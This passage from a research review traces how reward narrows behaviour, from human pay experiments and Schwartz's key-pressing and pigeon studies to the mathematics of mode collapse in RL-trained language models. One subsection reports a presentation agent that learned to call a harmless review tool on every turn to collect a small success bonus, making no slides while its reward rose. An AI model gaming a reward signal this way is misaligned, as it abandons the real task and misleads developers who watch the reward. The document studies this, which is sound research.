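| 3 | 93 | II, IV | 32 | $0.64 | $10 |
| 4 | 31 | II, IV | 32 | $0.08 per game | $4.92 per game |
| 5 | 318 | I, II, IV | 32 | $0.08 per game | $4.92 per game |

Each later experiment addressed a possible reason why no effect had appeared. Experiment 2 doubled the number of learning trials, in case 16 were too few. Experiment 3 replaced the chance of a bonus with a definite amount, in case people misunderstood or distrusted the lottery. In Experiments 4 and 5, everyone played four games, two at each pay level, so that they could see which games were worth more effort.

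Osborn Popp and colleagues found no reliable effect of pay on test scores in any of the five experiments. Higher pay didn't reliably make people spend longer on their answers either. In Experiment 1, the only one with all six types, they found no effect on any type, so there was no sign that pay held people back on the harder rules.

The results do not rule out a small effect, and the weak evidence for one points in opposite directions. In Experiment 2, higher pay was associated with slightly worse scores on Type II rules. Osborn Popp and colleagues call this inconclusive because the 95 percent interval includes zero, but the interval they report, from −0.04 to −0.005, excludes zero.

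In Experiment 5, by contrast, people did slightly better on Type II rules when the pay was higher. The data fit the hypothesis that pay has no effect better than the hypothesis that it helps, by a factor of about 5 for Type I and 3 for Type IV, but only 1.6 for Type II, which is very weak evidence. The researchers had planned to collect data until their tests gave a clear answer or they ran out of money, and the money ran out first.

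In Experiment 6, participants didn't have to discover the rule because it stayed on the screen. The 200 participants judged whether a display of 24 cards contained more from group A or group B, and the split was always 13 to 11. A correct answer earned between 0 and 32 points, depending on the trial, and points raised the chance of winning $10. When more points were at stake, people took considerably longer and answered slightly more accurately. In Zhou and Li's terms for language models, pay improved execution but had no clear effect on access.

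The comparison is imperfect because the counting task differs from the learning task in more than the need for discovery. Someone who counts carefully can nearly always get the right answer. In the learning experiments, motivated people could not ask for more examples. They could have studied each one for longer, but there was no sign in Experiment 1 that higher pay led them to do so. Osborn Popp and colleagues also acknowledge that rewards of hundreds of dollars might work where $10 did not.

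Test scores, like the solution times in the candle experiments, do not show how many ideas people tried. Osborn Popp and colleagues looked for signs that people learned simpler rules when pay was low, but the results were inconclusive because they had designed the experiments to measure success rather than strategy.

### Paying for creative work

Other experiments paid people for tasks with many possible answers. In *Creativity and Incentives*, Charness and Grieco (2019) gave 328 students either a "closed" or an "open" task. The closed task imposed constraints, and students either wrote a story using ten given words or found a way to get from the number 27 to the number 6. In the open task, they described an invention or a future city. Two judges scored the results for creativity from 1 to 10 without knowing how each student was paid.

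Some students received a flat $9. Others received the same $9 but knew that fellow students would rank their work. A third group competed for payments of $3 to $15 based on the ranking. In the closed task, the average score was 3.6 with flat pay alone, 5.1 with ranking and 5.9 with ranking and prizes. In the open task, the scores were 4.1, 5.2 and 5.1. Expecting to be ranked helped students with both tasks. Adding prizes helped only in the closed task, which had constraints, and did no visible harm in the open one. However, only the closed task had a mathematical option, so the two tasks differed in more than their constraints.

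Huo's experiment, in which piece rates worsened performance on insight problems, is the main evidence here that pay does harm. Huo gave 120 students seven minutes for each of six insight problems. Students on piece rates earned $6 plus $3 for each problem they solved, and the others earned a flat $15. Some students first spent about nine minutes learning to describe objects by their parts and physical properties, such as describing the rung of a ladder as a thin wooden rectangle. Piece rates did better than flat pay only among students with this training. Wieth explained Glucksberg's result by suggesting that people rushed into the obvious approach, but that explanation does not easily apply here because the payment did not reward speed. There were only about 20 students in each combination of pay and training.

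Huo also describes a 1973 study of the candle problem, in which Weisberg and Suls found that incentives led people to produce many variations on one type of solution instead of trying different types.

In a larger experiment, Sarrazin (2026, *Incentives and Creativity in Groups*) counted the ideas that 480 people produced in groups of three. The groups invented two-word clues for a target word, and another 160 people tried to guess the word from the clues. For the target "wind", the groups could not use "blow", "breeze" or "squall". Some groups received flat pay. The others competed for bonuses based on the number of clues, their quality (how easily someone could guess the word) or their originality. A computer measured originality by how distant the clue's words were in meaning from the target.

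Paying for quantity raised the number of clues from about 5.4 to 7.2 a round. It also made the average clue slightly more original, partly because people's later ideas tended to be more original than their first ones. Paying directly for originality had no significant effect on originality. Sarrazin suggests that people weren't sure what would count as original but could easily see how to produce more clues.

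The groups paid for quality provide the best test of narrowing, because they had a reason to settle on one good clue. They produced as many clues per round as the groups on flat pay, with a rough 95 percent range for the difference of 0.7 fewer to 0.7 more. Their clues could still have been more alike, since two similar clues count as two. All groups tended to drop their more original clues when they revised their lists and chose one to submit, so a group's final choice was a poor guide to the range of ideas it had considered.

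### Harm, or no help?

Reviews that combine many experiments show that pay often improves performance. *The effect of financial incentives on performance* (Garbers and Konradt, 2014) combined 116 studies of individual incentives and found that pay improved performance by an average of 0.32 standard deviations. The benefit was smaller for less complex tasks (0.19), contrary to the common view that pay helps mainly with simple work. But complex tasks do not necessarily require new ideas, so this result does not show that pay helps people find them.

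Two earlier reviews disagree about how pay affects performance on interesting tasks. In *Do Financial Incentives Help or Harm Performance in Interesting Tasks?*, Kim, Gerhart and Fang (2022) calculate that one found an average benefit of 0.79 standard deviations and the other an average harm of 0.13. Because these averages are so far apart, they cannot settle how pay affects discovery.

The claim that pay harms discovery has some support beyond Glucksberg and Huo. Sarrazin's literature review mentions a 2021 study by Kleine in which incentives worsened performance on the candle problem, whether the experimenter presented the money as a gain or as a loss to avoid. It also mentions a small 2020 study by Kachelmeier and colleagues in which incentives hurt creative performance when a problem had one solution but could help when the same problem allowed several. These results suggest that harm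 is most likely when success requires one unusual answer.

The evidence that pay often fails to help is stronger than the evidence that it does harm. Osborn Popp and colleagues found no reliable benefit in five experiments on learning rules, and in Nairobi a bonus of a month's income did little to improve performance on most of the reasoning problems. These studies are larger than most of those that found harm, and they tested a wide range of reward sizes.

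Incentives can help discovery, though. Wieth's students solved about 10 percentage points more insight problems when they could earn permission to leave early. Incentives may help when people can check their own answers. Someone who guesses that the lilies cover half the lake on day 30 can work out that they would then cover all of it on day 31. People can check the price of the bat and ball the same way. An incentive to be right gives them a reason to check the obvious answer and reject it. In the card task, people can find out that a plausible rule is wrong only when a card contradicts it, however hard they think. No experiment here tested this explanation directly, but it would account for why incentives helped with some problems that have a tempting wrong answer and not with learning a rule.

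## Habits left by past reward: Schwartz's key-pressing experiments

Prizes and pay are incentives for the current task. The closest human counterpart to training a policy is an experiment in which researchers reward people over many trials and then give them a new problem.

The psychologist Barry Schwartz (1982), in *Reinforcement-Induced Behavioral Stereotypy*, reported seven such experiments with 115 undergraduates. The students had two keys, and a trial earned a reward if they pressed each key exactly four times, in any order. Successful trials differed only in which four of the eight presses fell on the left key, so 8!/(4! × 4!) = 70 different sequences earned the same reward.

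This task shows narrowing much more directly than the candle problem, because the experimenter can see which of the 70 solutions a person uses and how often. The entropy of a person's choices ranges from zero, if they always use the same solution, to ln 70 (about 4.25 nats), if they use all 70 equally often. Like a program that checks only the final answer to a math problem, the reward gives no reason to prefer one valid solution over another.

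### One sequence out of seventy

The students nevertheless came to repeat particular sequences, a habit psychologists call stereotypy. When Schwartz rewarded only some of the 70 sequences, students settled on sequences from that smaller set. Pigeons had done much the same in an earlier study, *Development Of Complex, Stereotyped Behavior In Pigeons* (Schwartz, 1980). Pecks on one key moved a light down a grid, pecks on the other moved it across, and the bird got food when the light reached the opposite corner. Each of the 12 birds developed its own dominant sequence.

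When Schwartz stopped the rewards, both the students and the pigeons produced more varied sequences. They had come to favour one sequence but could still produce others. A person who keeps pressing keys without reward learns that the old sequence no longer works. A language model with fixed parameters would not regain variety in this way.

Repeating a sequence that works is also sensible, because trying others brings no extra reward and risks a mistake. It becomes a problem only when someone needs to know why the sequence works. Suppose a new rule also requires the first two presses to be on the left key, which 15 of the 70 sequences satisfy. A person who keeps entering LLLLRRRR earns a reward every time but never learns whether the rule concerns the first two presses, the first four or the last one. Trying LLRRLLRR would show that four left presses at the start are unnecessary.

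Schwartz tested whether the habit interferes with finding rules. Students told from the start to look for the rule did not become stereotyped. But students who had already earned rewards for successful sequences were worse at finding rules later. This happened whether or not the rewards continued during the search, so current incentives cannot fully explain it. The earlier rewards, or the practice that came with them, must have had a lasting effect.

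In the card-sorting experiments of Osborn Popp and colleagues, by contrast, higher pay had no reliable effect on learning a rule. The difference may be that people in the card task saw whichever card came next, so a habit could not limit the evidence they got. Schwartz's students had to produce their own evidence by choosing which sequences to try, so a habit of repeating one sequence would limit what they learned. However, the two sets of experiments also differed in when the reward came, and Schwartz's were small, with an average of about 16 students each.

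### Reward or practice?

Steele, Hayes and Brownstein (1990), in *Reinforcement, stereotypy, and rule discovery*, did not find the same harm. They rewarded one group of college students for pressing two keys in a particular sequence. A second group received rewards that did not depend on what they pressed, and a third had no preliminary session. All three groups then tried to discover rules that required four presses on each key and a further condition.

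The two groups that had the preliminary session were equally repetitive during it. Steele and colleagues suggest that the repetition came from repeatedly doing the same task, rather than from the link between a sequence and its reward. This is reasonable, but a reward given regardless of the sequence still follows whatever the student has just pressed, and might strengthen it by accident.

Their other finding is harder to reconcile with Schwartz's. All three groups solved the same number of problems in the same number of trials. If a history of reward impairs the search for rules, the students with no such history should have done better.

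In a later chapter, *The Experimental Synthesis Of Behavior*, Schwartz (1988) acknowledged that the preliminary sessions had combined reward with a task that produces a great deal of repetition, either of which could cause trouble later. The chapter also reported four more experiments in which a history of reward for particular successful patterns hurt people's performance on later tasks quite unlike the original. Such harm would be more serious than a leftover preference for LLLLRRRR, because it would mean people had learned a general way of approaching problems.

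Reward does not always lead to repetition. Jones and Mechner (2020) had people enter sequences on a keyboard and found that complete sequences stayed highly varied, even though the reward did not depend on variety.

### Varying no more than necessary

Rewarding variety did not eliminate repetition. In Schwartz's sixth experiment, the reward depended on how much students varied their sequences, and they varied them only as much as the requirement demanded. They now repeated a pattern of sequences instead of a single sequence, which Schwartz called "higher-order" stereotypy.

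Such a rule can require little variety. If each sequence only has to differ from the one before, a student can alternate between LLLLRRRR and RRRRLLLL forever and earn a reward on every trial. The student then uses only 2 of the 70 solutions, a coverage of about 3 percent and an entropy of ln 2, or 0.69 nats. If each sequence has to differ from the last five, rotating through six is enough. In general, a rule that compares each sequence with the previous n requires only n + 1 different sequences, and anyone who knows the rotation can predict all of them.

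Schwartz wanted variety but rewarded students for passing a particular test of it. A fixed rotation passed that test, so the students had no reason to do more. Developers who reward language models for varied answers risk the same result.

Pigeons and children required to vary their sequences sometimes meet the requirement by following a fixed pattern. Nergaard and Holth (2020), in *A Critical Review of the Support for Variability as an Operant Dimension*, describe pigeons that developed fixed patterns when each sequence of four pecks had to differ from the last one or the last five. When it had to differ from the last ten, the birds developed no such pattern and earned far less food. In another study, children arranged coloured blocks in sequences that had to differ from their previous four. Most varied their sequences, but some kept to a higher-order pattern.

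The pigeons' results suggest that rotating through sequences is easy only while the animal can keep track of the rotation. A rotation needs eleven sequences to satisfy a rule that compares each sequence with the previous ten, and pecking irregularly takes less memory. A demanding rule may therefore produce more variety than it requires, but also more failures.

### Why Schwartz's pigeons failed to vary

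In *Failure To Produce Response Variability With Reinforcement* (Schwartz, 1982), a pigeon got food only if it pecked each key four times and its sequence differed from the one before. No pigeon produced more than a few different sequences or earned more than half of the available food. Schwartz then trained them to alternate between two sequences, which would have earned food on every trial under the original rule. They still failed when that rule returned. Schwartz concluded that the pleasure of a reward makes an animal repeat what it has just done, even when repeating means getting less food.

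Neuringer (2004), in *Reinforced Variability in Animals and People*, instead blames the requirement of four pecks on each key. In 1985 Page and Neuringer dropped that requirement and gave pigeons food whenever a sequence of eight pecks differed from earlier ones. The birds varied their sequences widely, and their pecking came close to random even when each sequence had to differ from all of the previous 50.

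The requirement of four pecks on each key matters because only 70 of the 2^8 = 256 possible sequences of eight pecks on two keys meet it. The table compares two ways of earning food under different rules: rotating through a fixed set of sequences and choosing a key at random for every peck.

| What earns food | Smallest rotation that always succeeds | Success rate of random pecking |
|---|---:|---:|
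| Four pecks on each key, different from the last sequence (Schwartz) | 2 | 27% |
| Any eight pecks, different from the last sequence | 2 | 99.6% |
| Any eight pecks, different from each of the last 50 | 51 | 82% |

Schwartz's rule required four pecks on each key, so a bird that pecked at random would go without food on nearly three trials in four. Without that requirement, random pecking nearly always earns food, and the bird does not have to remember anything.

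Schwartz's rule also let a bird keep earning food with a single favourite sequence. As Nergaard and Holth explain, a fifth peck on either key ended the trial without food, but on the next trial the favourite counted as different from the failed attempt and could earn food again. A bird that alternated between its favourite and a mistake would earn food on half its trials without learning a second valid sequence.

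Page and Neuringer also tested whether the birds varied their sequences because food depended on it. In a comparison condition, the birds got food just as often, but it no longer depended on varying. They varied their sequences less, and easy ones, such as eight pecks on one key, became common.

Nergaard and Holth doubt that the four-and-four requirement fully explains Schwartz's results. When Page and Neuringer repeated his procedure, the birds earned less food with the requirement than without it, but their sequences were more varied. The requirement therefore explains the low earnings of Schwartz's birds better than it explains their repetitive sequences.

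In most of their experiments, Page and Neuringer also darkened the keys for a moment after each peck, which Schwartz had not done. Pigeons tend to peck rapidly at one key, and a forced pause interrupts this. In a separate experiment by Morris, each sequence of four pecks had to differ from the previous two sequences. Fewer than 32 percent met the rule when the birds could peck freely, compared with about 75 percent when they had to wait two seconds between pecks. Both changes probably helped the birds vary their pecking, because dropping the requirement meant that variation was rewarded and the pause made it easier.

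The two sides also disagree about what the birds learned. Neuringer treats variability as a feature of behaviour that reward can strengthen directly, like speed or force. Nergaard and Holth think reward still makes an animal repeat whatever has just worked, but the repetition earns nothing, so the animal tries something else and the cycle starts again. They cite rats that tended to begin a new sequence on the lever that had just earned food, and to switch levers after a failure. On either account, behaviour stays varied only if repetition is not rewarded.

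Reward can produce variety in people too. Neuringer asked students to type ones and zeros at random, which people normally do badly. With feedback from an increasing number of statistical tests, the students learned to pass all ten. Nergaard and Holth object that the experimenter also explained the tests and suggested how to adjust, so instruction may explain much of the improvement.

That objection does not apply to an experiment by Ross and Neuringer, in which students drew rectangles on a computer screen. To earn points, each group had to keep one feature constant (size, shape or position) and vary the other two. The experimenters did not tell them this, and most students could not say why some rectangles earned points. Each group still learned to repeat the right feature and vary the others.

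### Does rewarding variety help people learn?

If a habit prevents people from discovering what works, rewarding them for trying different things might help, as it did with rats. Neuringer and colleagues gave rats food whenever they pressed two levers in a difficult order, right-left-left-right-left. Rats that got food only for this sequence rarely produced it and eventually stopped pressing. Other rats kept pressing because they occasionally got extra food, but only those that had to vary their sequences to get it learned the difficult one.

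The first attempts to show the same effect in people produced the opposite result. Doolan and Bizo (2013), in *Reinforced Behavioral Variability in Humans*, asked 39 students to work out which six-digit sequence of ones and twos was correct. The answer, 211212, always earned a point. For one group of 13, this was the only way to earn points. A second group also earned a point about once a minute for any other sequence, and a third earned these extra points only for sequences they had seldom used.

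By the last sixth of the session, 8 of the 13 students without extra points were entering the correct sequence at least 90 percent of the time, compared with 2 of the 13 in each of the other groups. An earlier study by Maes and van der Goot, using the same sequence, also found that students did best when only the correct answer earned a reward.

Students who earned extra points for any sequence, varied or not, did about as badly as those who had to vary, so these results do not show that variety itself is harmful. The instructions told everyone to work out what a correct sequence was, so a point for a wrong answer was misleading evidence. People also needed less help than the rats, since they kept trying without extra rewards. With only 64 possible sequences and up to 360 attempts, even someone typing at random would probably enter the right one several times.

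In a later experiment, however, Hansson and Neuringer (2018), in *Reinforcement of variability facilitates learning in humans*, turned the task into a computer game and found that students who also earned rewards for varying were more likely than others to learn a difficult sequence. Whether such rewards help people therefore seems to depend on how they are presented and on whether people would have explored enough without them.

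There is fairly firm evidence that people repeat a rewarded solution when many others would work, although Steele and colleagues give reason to think that practice alone may explain much of this repetition. Reward can clearly also produce variety if repeating a solution is no longer rewarded, but a weak requirement to vary may produce very little. Researchers still disagree about whether past reward makes people worse at solving the next problem. A larger experiment could settle this by comparing students who practise for reward, students who practise just as long without reward, and students who do not practise. Steele and colleagues came close to this design, but even their comparison group received rewards.

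## Why maximizing reward concentrates a policy: an example with three answers

Schwartz's experiments could not cleanly separate the effect of reward from the effect of practice. A language model's training objective is a formula, so we can calculate much of what reward does.

Suppose a question has two correct answers, A and B, such as two methods for solving the same problem. Before reward training, a model gives A 30 percent of the time, B 3 percent of the time, and wrong answers the remaining 67 percent.

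### The best policy under a KL penalty

Developers who use a KL penalty train the policy π to maximize

J(π) = E[R(y)] − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here E[R(y)] is the average reward of the policy's answers, and π_ref is the reference policy, usually the model before reward training. The KL divergence is the average of ln(π(y)/π_ref(y)) over the policy's answers. It is zero if the policy has not changed. A policy that always gave answer A would have a divergence of ln(1/0.30), or about 1.20. With β = 0.1, the penalty would be 0.12, so a reward of 1 would give a score of 0.88.

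At the best policy, shifting a little probability from one answer to another cannot raise the score. This means that R(y) − β ln(π(y)/π_ref(y)) has the same value for every answer, which gives

π*(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(R(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Researchers have long known this formula. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, used it to ask whether the best policy would be varied even if training worked perfectly.

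A correct answer gets a reward of 1 and a wrong answer gets 0. With β = 1, the formula first multiplies the probability of each correct answer by e, about 2.72, and leaves the probability of wrong answers unchanged. Dividing by the new total then gives probabilities of 0.52 for A, 0.05 for B and 0.43 for wrong answers. The table also shows smaller values of β, which mean stronger optimization pressure, and a case in which B gets a slightly lower reward than A.

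| Reward for A and B | β | A | B | Wrong | A to B |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Before training | – | 0.30 | 0.03 | 0.67 | 10 to 1 |
| 1 and 1 | 1 | 0.52 | 0.05 | 0.43 | 10 to 1 |
| 1 and 1 | 0.1 | 0.91 | 0.09 | 0.0001 | 10 to 1 |
| 1 and 0.9 | 1 | 0.52 | 0.05 | 0.43 | 11 to 1 |
| 1 and 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.96 | 0.04 | 0.0001 | 27 to 1 |
| 1 and 0.9 | 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.000005 | 0 | 220,000 to 1 |

With equal rewards, the best policy keeps every correct answer. B becomes three times as likely, and the chance that it appears among eight sampled answers rises from 22 to 53 percent. The entropy over all three answers falls from 0.73 to 0.31 nats, but only because the policy no longer gives wrong answers.

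GX-Chen and colleagues still count this as a failure of variety, because they want all good answers to have a high probability. The ratio of A to B stays at 10 to 1 whatever the value of β, so an answer that was rare relative to other correct answers before training remains so afterwards. "Designed to mode collapse" is a strong description of this case, since the policy only inherits an imbalance from the reference model.

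It fits the case of unequal rewards much better. The ratio of A to B is then

(0.30/0.03) × exp((R(A) − R(B))/β)

so a fixed difference in reward matters exponentially more as β shrinks. With β = 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues describe as commonly used, a difference of 0.1 multiplies the ratio by about 10^43. Small differences of this kind are normal in RLHF, where a reward model seldom gives two answers exactly the same score. They can also arise in RLVR if developers add a bonus for brevity or neat formatting.

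Strong pressure can narrow the policy to an answer that was originally rare. B started at 3 percent. If B earns a reward of 1 and A earns 0.9, the two are equally likely at β = 0.043. Below that value B is more likely, and at β = 0.01 it is about 2,200 times as likely as A.

Under the same formula, every answer that the reference policy could give keeps some probability, because exp(R(y)/β) is never zero. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) uses this to argue that collapse cannot happen, but a nonzero probability gives little protection in practice. In the last row of the table, a user would have to draw about 220,000 answers on average to see B once.

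### Why the commoner answer grows faster

The formula describes the policy that training would reach if it maximized its objective exactly. Actual training moves towards that policy in small steps based on samples, which can favour A even when A and B earn the same reward.

A popular algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), samples a group of answers to each question and subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward. The result is the answer's *advantage*. The algorithm makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

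The probability that a group of eight answers contains no B is 0.97^8, or 78 percent. Nearly all of these groups contain at least one A and one mistake, so the update raises A's probability relative to B's, although B is just as correct. The update directly raises B's probability only when B is sampled, and A is sampled ten times as often.

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, derive an equation for this effect. Their simplified policy has one adjustable score z_i for each answer i and chooses that answer with probability p_i = exp(z_i)/Σ exp(z_k). Training continuously adjusts the scores in the direction that raises expected reward fastest, with no KL penalty.

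A small increase in z_i raises the expected reward at the rate p_i × a_i, where a_i is the advantage of answer i, its reward minus the policy's average reward. The factor p_i appears because the policy gives that answer only a fraction p_i of the time. Training therefore changes z_i at this rate. Since ln(p_i/p_j) equals z_i − z_j, the ratio of two answers changes according to

d/dt ln(p_i/p_j) = p_i a_i − p_j a_j

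At the start of the example, the average reward is 0.33, so both correct answers, A and B, have an advantage of 0.67. The score of A grows at a rate of 0.30 × 0.67 = 0.20 and the score of B at a rate of 0.03 × 0.67 = 0.02, only because A was already more common.

### Is collapse inevitable?

Sinha and colleagues conclude that a policy inevitably collapses onto one answer even when rewards are equal, and that the ratio grows exponentially. The example supports the direction of this claim but not the exponential rate.

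If P is the total probability of a correct answer, both correct answers have an advantage of 1 − P. The equation becomes

d/dt ln(p_A/p_B) = (p_A − p_B) × (1 − P)

As mistakes become rarer, 1 − P approaches zero and the drift slows, but it never stops because the policy always keeps some chance of a mistake. The next table gives the exact solution for the example, treating all mistakes as a single answer.

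| Share of answers that are correct | A | B | A to B |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 33% | 30.0% | 3.0% | 10 to 1 |
| 50% | 46.6% | 3.4% | 14 to 1 |
| 90% | 87.8% | 2.2% | 39 to 1 |
| 99% | 98.2% | 0.8% | 128 to 1 |
| 99.9% | 99.7% | 0.2% | 404 to 1 |

B's probability rises slightly at first, because B picks up some of the probability that the mistakes lose, and then falls. Late in training, the ratio grows only with the square root of training time, so doubling it takes about four times as long, and the policy never collapses completely in finite time. But training from 90 percent correct to 99.9 percent still narrows the policy considerably for a modest gain in accuracy, because B loses about nine tenths of its remaining share.

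The exact figures depend on how the 67 percent is divided among mistakes. If it consists of many rare mistakes, training lowers the probability of each one only weakly, so most of the gain in accuracy has to come from raising A. The ratio is then about 181 to 1 when accuracy reaches 90 percent.

Sinha and colleagues also argue that a KL penalty only opposes the collapse. In the example it does more, because the best policy under the penalty has a ratio of 10 to 1. Training that overshoots this ratio should eventually return to it, but perhaps very slowly, because B's low probability also weakens the push to raise it.

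Two experiments suggest that policies often stay collapsed in real training. GX-Chen and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model to output either 1 or 2, with a reward of 1 for either number in the right format. They repeated the training with several values of β and different random seeds. In all but one of the ordinary runs, the model ended up outputting only one number. In most, that number was 1, which the model had preferred before training.

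The collapse must have come from the training process, because the same paper's formula for the best policy cannot explain it. With equal rewards, the best policy keeps the original ratio of 1s to 2s, but a few runs ended up producing more of the number that was less likely at the start. Chance probably played a part. If 2 made up most of the early samples, it would have received the larger updates from then on.

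Sinha and colleagues tested a small grid world in which 35 paths led to outcome A and 7 led to outcome B, both with the same reward. Early in training, GRPO's samples reached both outcomes, but by the end nearly all of them reached A. A policy that used all 42 successful paths equally would reach A only five times as often as B, so the entropy bonus used in training was far too weak to keep the paths equally likely. Both teams propose changing the reward so that rare correct answers earn more.

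### When the model cannot represent the best policy

In RLVR, rewards are usually 1 or 0, and some developers drop the KL penalty. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, shows that with such rewards and no penalty, the objective has no unique solution. A policy that always gives A earns an average reward of 1, as does one that always gives B or one that gives any mixture of the two. The objective therefore neither favours nor opposes variety.

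Even a tiny KL penalty breaks the tie. As β approaches zero, the best policy approaches what Dymetman calls the filtered model, which is the original model with its wrong answers removed. In the example, the filtered model gives A 91 percent of the time and B 9 percent. It has only a small advantage over a policy that always gives A. Its KL divergence from the original model is 1.11, compared with 1.20 for the always-A policy, so at β = 0.01 it scores only about 0.001 higher. The always-A policy would score higher if its error rate were even 0.1 percentage points lower than the filtered model's.

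This matters because a model may not be able to match the filtered model exactly. A language model can easily learn to repeat one correct answer, but to reproduce the right mixture of all correct answers, it must learn the right probability at every point where they diverge. If it can only approximate the mixture, some of its attempts will be wrong, and with a small β the objective penalizes those mistakes more than the lost variety.

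Dymetman demonstrates this with sequences of three digits, each 0, 1 or 2, that count as correct if the first and last digits match. Nine of the 27 possible sequences are correct. The trained policy chooses the last digit based only on the middle one, without access to the first. It can still succeed by repeating one digit throughout. At β = 0.2, the sequences 000, 111 and 222 together had 97 percent of the probability. At β = 0.1, 000 alone had 97 percent. The filtered model would have given about half its probability to the other six correct sequences.

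The policy's poor memory explains why it stopped producing those six, but not why it went from three sequences to one. It could have kept 000, 111 and 222 by copying each digit from the one before, which makes no mistakes and has a smaller KL penalty than producing only 000. As in the experiment with 1s and 2s, the path of training must have caused the drop from three to one. Dymetman also tried a policy that could represent the filtered model exactly, and it too collapsed when β was small.

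Keeping more variety would have made the limited policy less accurate. The version closest to the filtered model, by one standard measure of closeness, was correct only about 39 percent of the time, barely better than the 35 percent before training. Modern language models have far better memory than this toy, so the trade-off should be milder for them. Dymetman presents the extension to real models as a qualitative prediction, without a proof.

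### Entropy and performance in real training

In *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured how concentration and accuracy develop together. They trained 11 base models, ranging from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, on math and programming problems without a KL penalty. Entropy fell steeply at first, then kept falling towards zero. On average, 73 percent of the fall in entropy and 76 percent of the gain in performance came in the first 200 of 2,400 training steps.

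A simple formula fitted the results closely:

R = −a × exp(H) + b

R is performance on test problems, H is the average entropy of the model's choice of each token, and a and b are constants fitted to each model and set of training data. When entropy reaches zero, performance reaches its ceiling of b − a. If a were 0.2 and b were 0.6, a model with an entropy of 0.5 would score 27 percent, and its ceiling would be 40 percent. Cui and colleagues describe this relationship as trading entropy for performance.

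The fall in entropy and the growing ratio of A to B have the same cause. A policy becomes more concentrated when training raises the probability of an answer that is already likely, and less concentrated when it raises the probability of a rare one. Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning*, show that entropy falls when the more likely choices tend to have higher advantages. A model that is already good at a task is therefore especially prone to losing entropy, because its most likely answers are usually right.

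However, entropy is an imperfect measure of the variety of correct answers. In the three-answer example, the most likely answer is wrong at first. As training without a KL penalty corrects this, total entropy rises from 0.73 to 0.81 nats. But the variety that matters to a supervisor falls, because the ratio of A to B, the two correct answers, grows from 10:1 to about 15:1. Token entropy also includes differences in wording, which may not reflect different solutions.

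Later experiments suggest that models can improve without losing entropy. Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, trained a 7-billion-parameter math model with a bonus that switched on whenever entropy fell below its starting level. The same model trained without the bonus improved quickly and then levelled off on a set of competition problems, while the model with the bonus kept improving and overtook it. This shows that the ceiling is avoidable, but it does not refute the formula, which Cui and colleagues fitted to training without such measures.

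Jin and colleagues also found that the link between entropy and accuracy varied greatly between tests. During training on math, lower entropy was strongly associated with higher average scores on programming problems (a rank correlation of −0.89 between entropy and score) and less strongly with lower scores on following instructions (0.63). On all five math tests, lower entropy was associated with a lower chance of solving a problem at least once in 64 attempts, though the link was weak on two of them.

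Jin and colleagues increased optimization pressure by updating the model four times on each batch of answers instead of once. Entropy fell faster and the training reward rose, but average accuracy on new math problems improved by less than one percentage point, and the chance of at least one success in 64 attempts fell.

Some of the narrowing comes from implementation details, not the objective. Many algorithms limit how far one round of updates can raise or lower a token's probability. Petrenko and colleagues found that common training software rounds the model's outputs to 16 bits before applying these limits. The rounding makes the upper limit take effect too early and the lower limit too late, which holds back rare tokens that should become more likely. Using full precision for this calculation removes the bias.

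### An agent that only reviewed its slides

In all these examples, the policy settled on something correct. Ananda Kumar and Arunachalam (2026), in *Learning to Present*, describe a model that narrowed to a useless action. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to make business presentations using 14 tools for tasks such as searching the web, writing an outline, and creating and editing slides. The model had up to 35 turns per presentation.

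After each turn, the model earned a reward equal to the change in the presentation's quality, plus 0.01 if the tool ran successfully or minus 0.02 if it failed. One tool, `review_deck`, reported on the slides without changing them. It always ran successfully, even when there were no slides, so every call earned the model 0.01.

Training worked well at first. After 200 steps, the model's quality score had risen from 0.544 to 0.724, and it completed 46 of 48 test presentations. By step 300, it took two useful actions and then called `review_deck` for the remaining 33 turns. By step 1,000, it called `review_deck` on all 35 turns and made no slides. The average training reward rose throughout the collapse, from about −0.6 just after step 200 to about −0.1 after step 500, so a developer watching only the reward would have thought the model was still improving.

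Ananda Kumar and Arunachalam blame three features: the bonus given for harmless actions, the absence of a KL penalty (β = 0), and the use of groups of only two samples. With two samples, the algorithm rescales the advantages to +1 for the better and −1 for the worse, however small the difference in reward. A reward difference of 0.01 therefore updated the policy as strongly as a large improvement in the slides would have. They did not change these features one at a time, so it is unclear which mattered most.

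The flawed reward alone does not explain the result, because the model switched to a safer behavior that earned less. Calling `review_deck` 35 times earned a total of 0.35, while a presentation as good as the model's at step 200 would have earned about 0.72 from the improvement in quality alone. Once both samples in a group called `review_deck`, they earned the same reward and neither had an advantage, so the algorithm had no signal for returning to the more rewarding behavior.

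## Many attempts per problem: base models against reward-trained models

In the three-answer example, a policy that stops giving answer B can still solve the problem with A. On a harder problem, the rare answer may be the only correct one, and a policy that stops giving it will fail no matter how many attempts it gets. Researchers look for such losses by having a model attempt each problem many times before and after reward training and comparing pass@k.

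Suppose a base model solves an easy problem in half its attempts and a hard one in 2 percent. After training, it always solves the easy problem and never solves the hard one.

| Attempts per problem (k) | Base model, easy problem | Base model, hard problem | Base model, average | Trained model, average |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.26 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.88 | 0.06 | 0.47 | 0.50 |
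| 4 | 0.94 | 0.08 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| 16 | 1.00 | 0.28 | 0.64 | 0.50 |
| 64 | 1.00 | 0.73 | 0.86 | 0.50 |

With one attempt per problem, the reward-trained model scores nearly twice as high as the base model. Extra attempts don't raise its score, so the base model leads from four attempts on.

Pass@k still cannot reveal a loss of methods on problems that the model continues to solve.

### The crossing in real models

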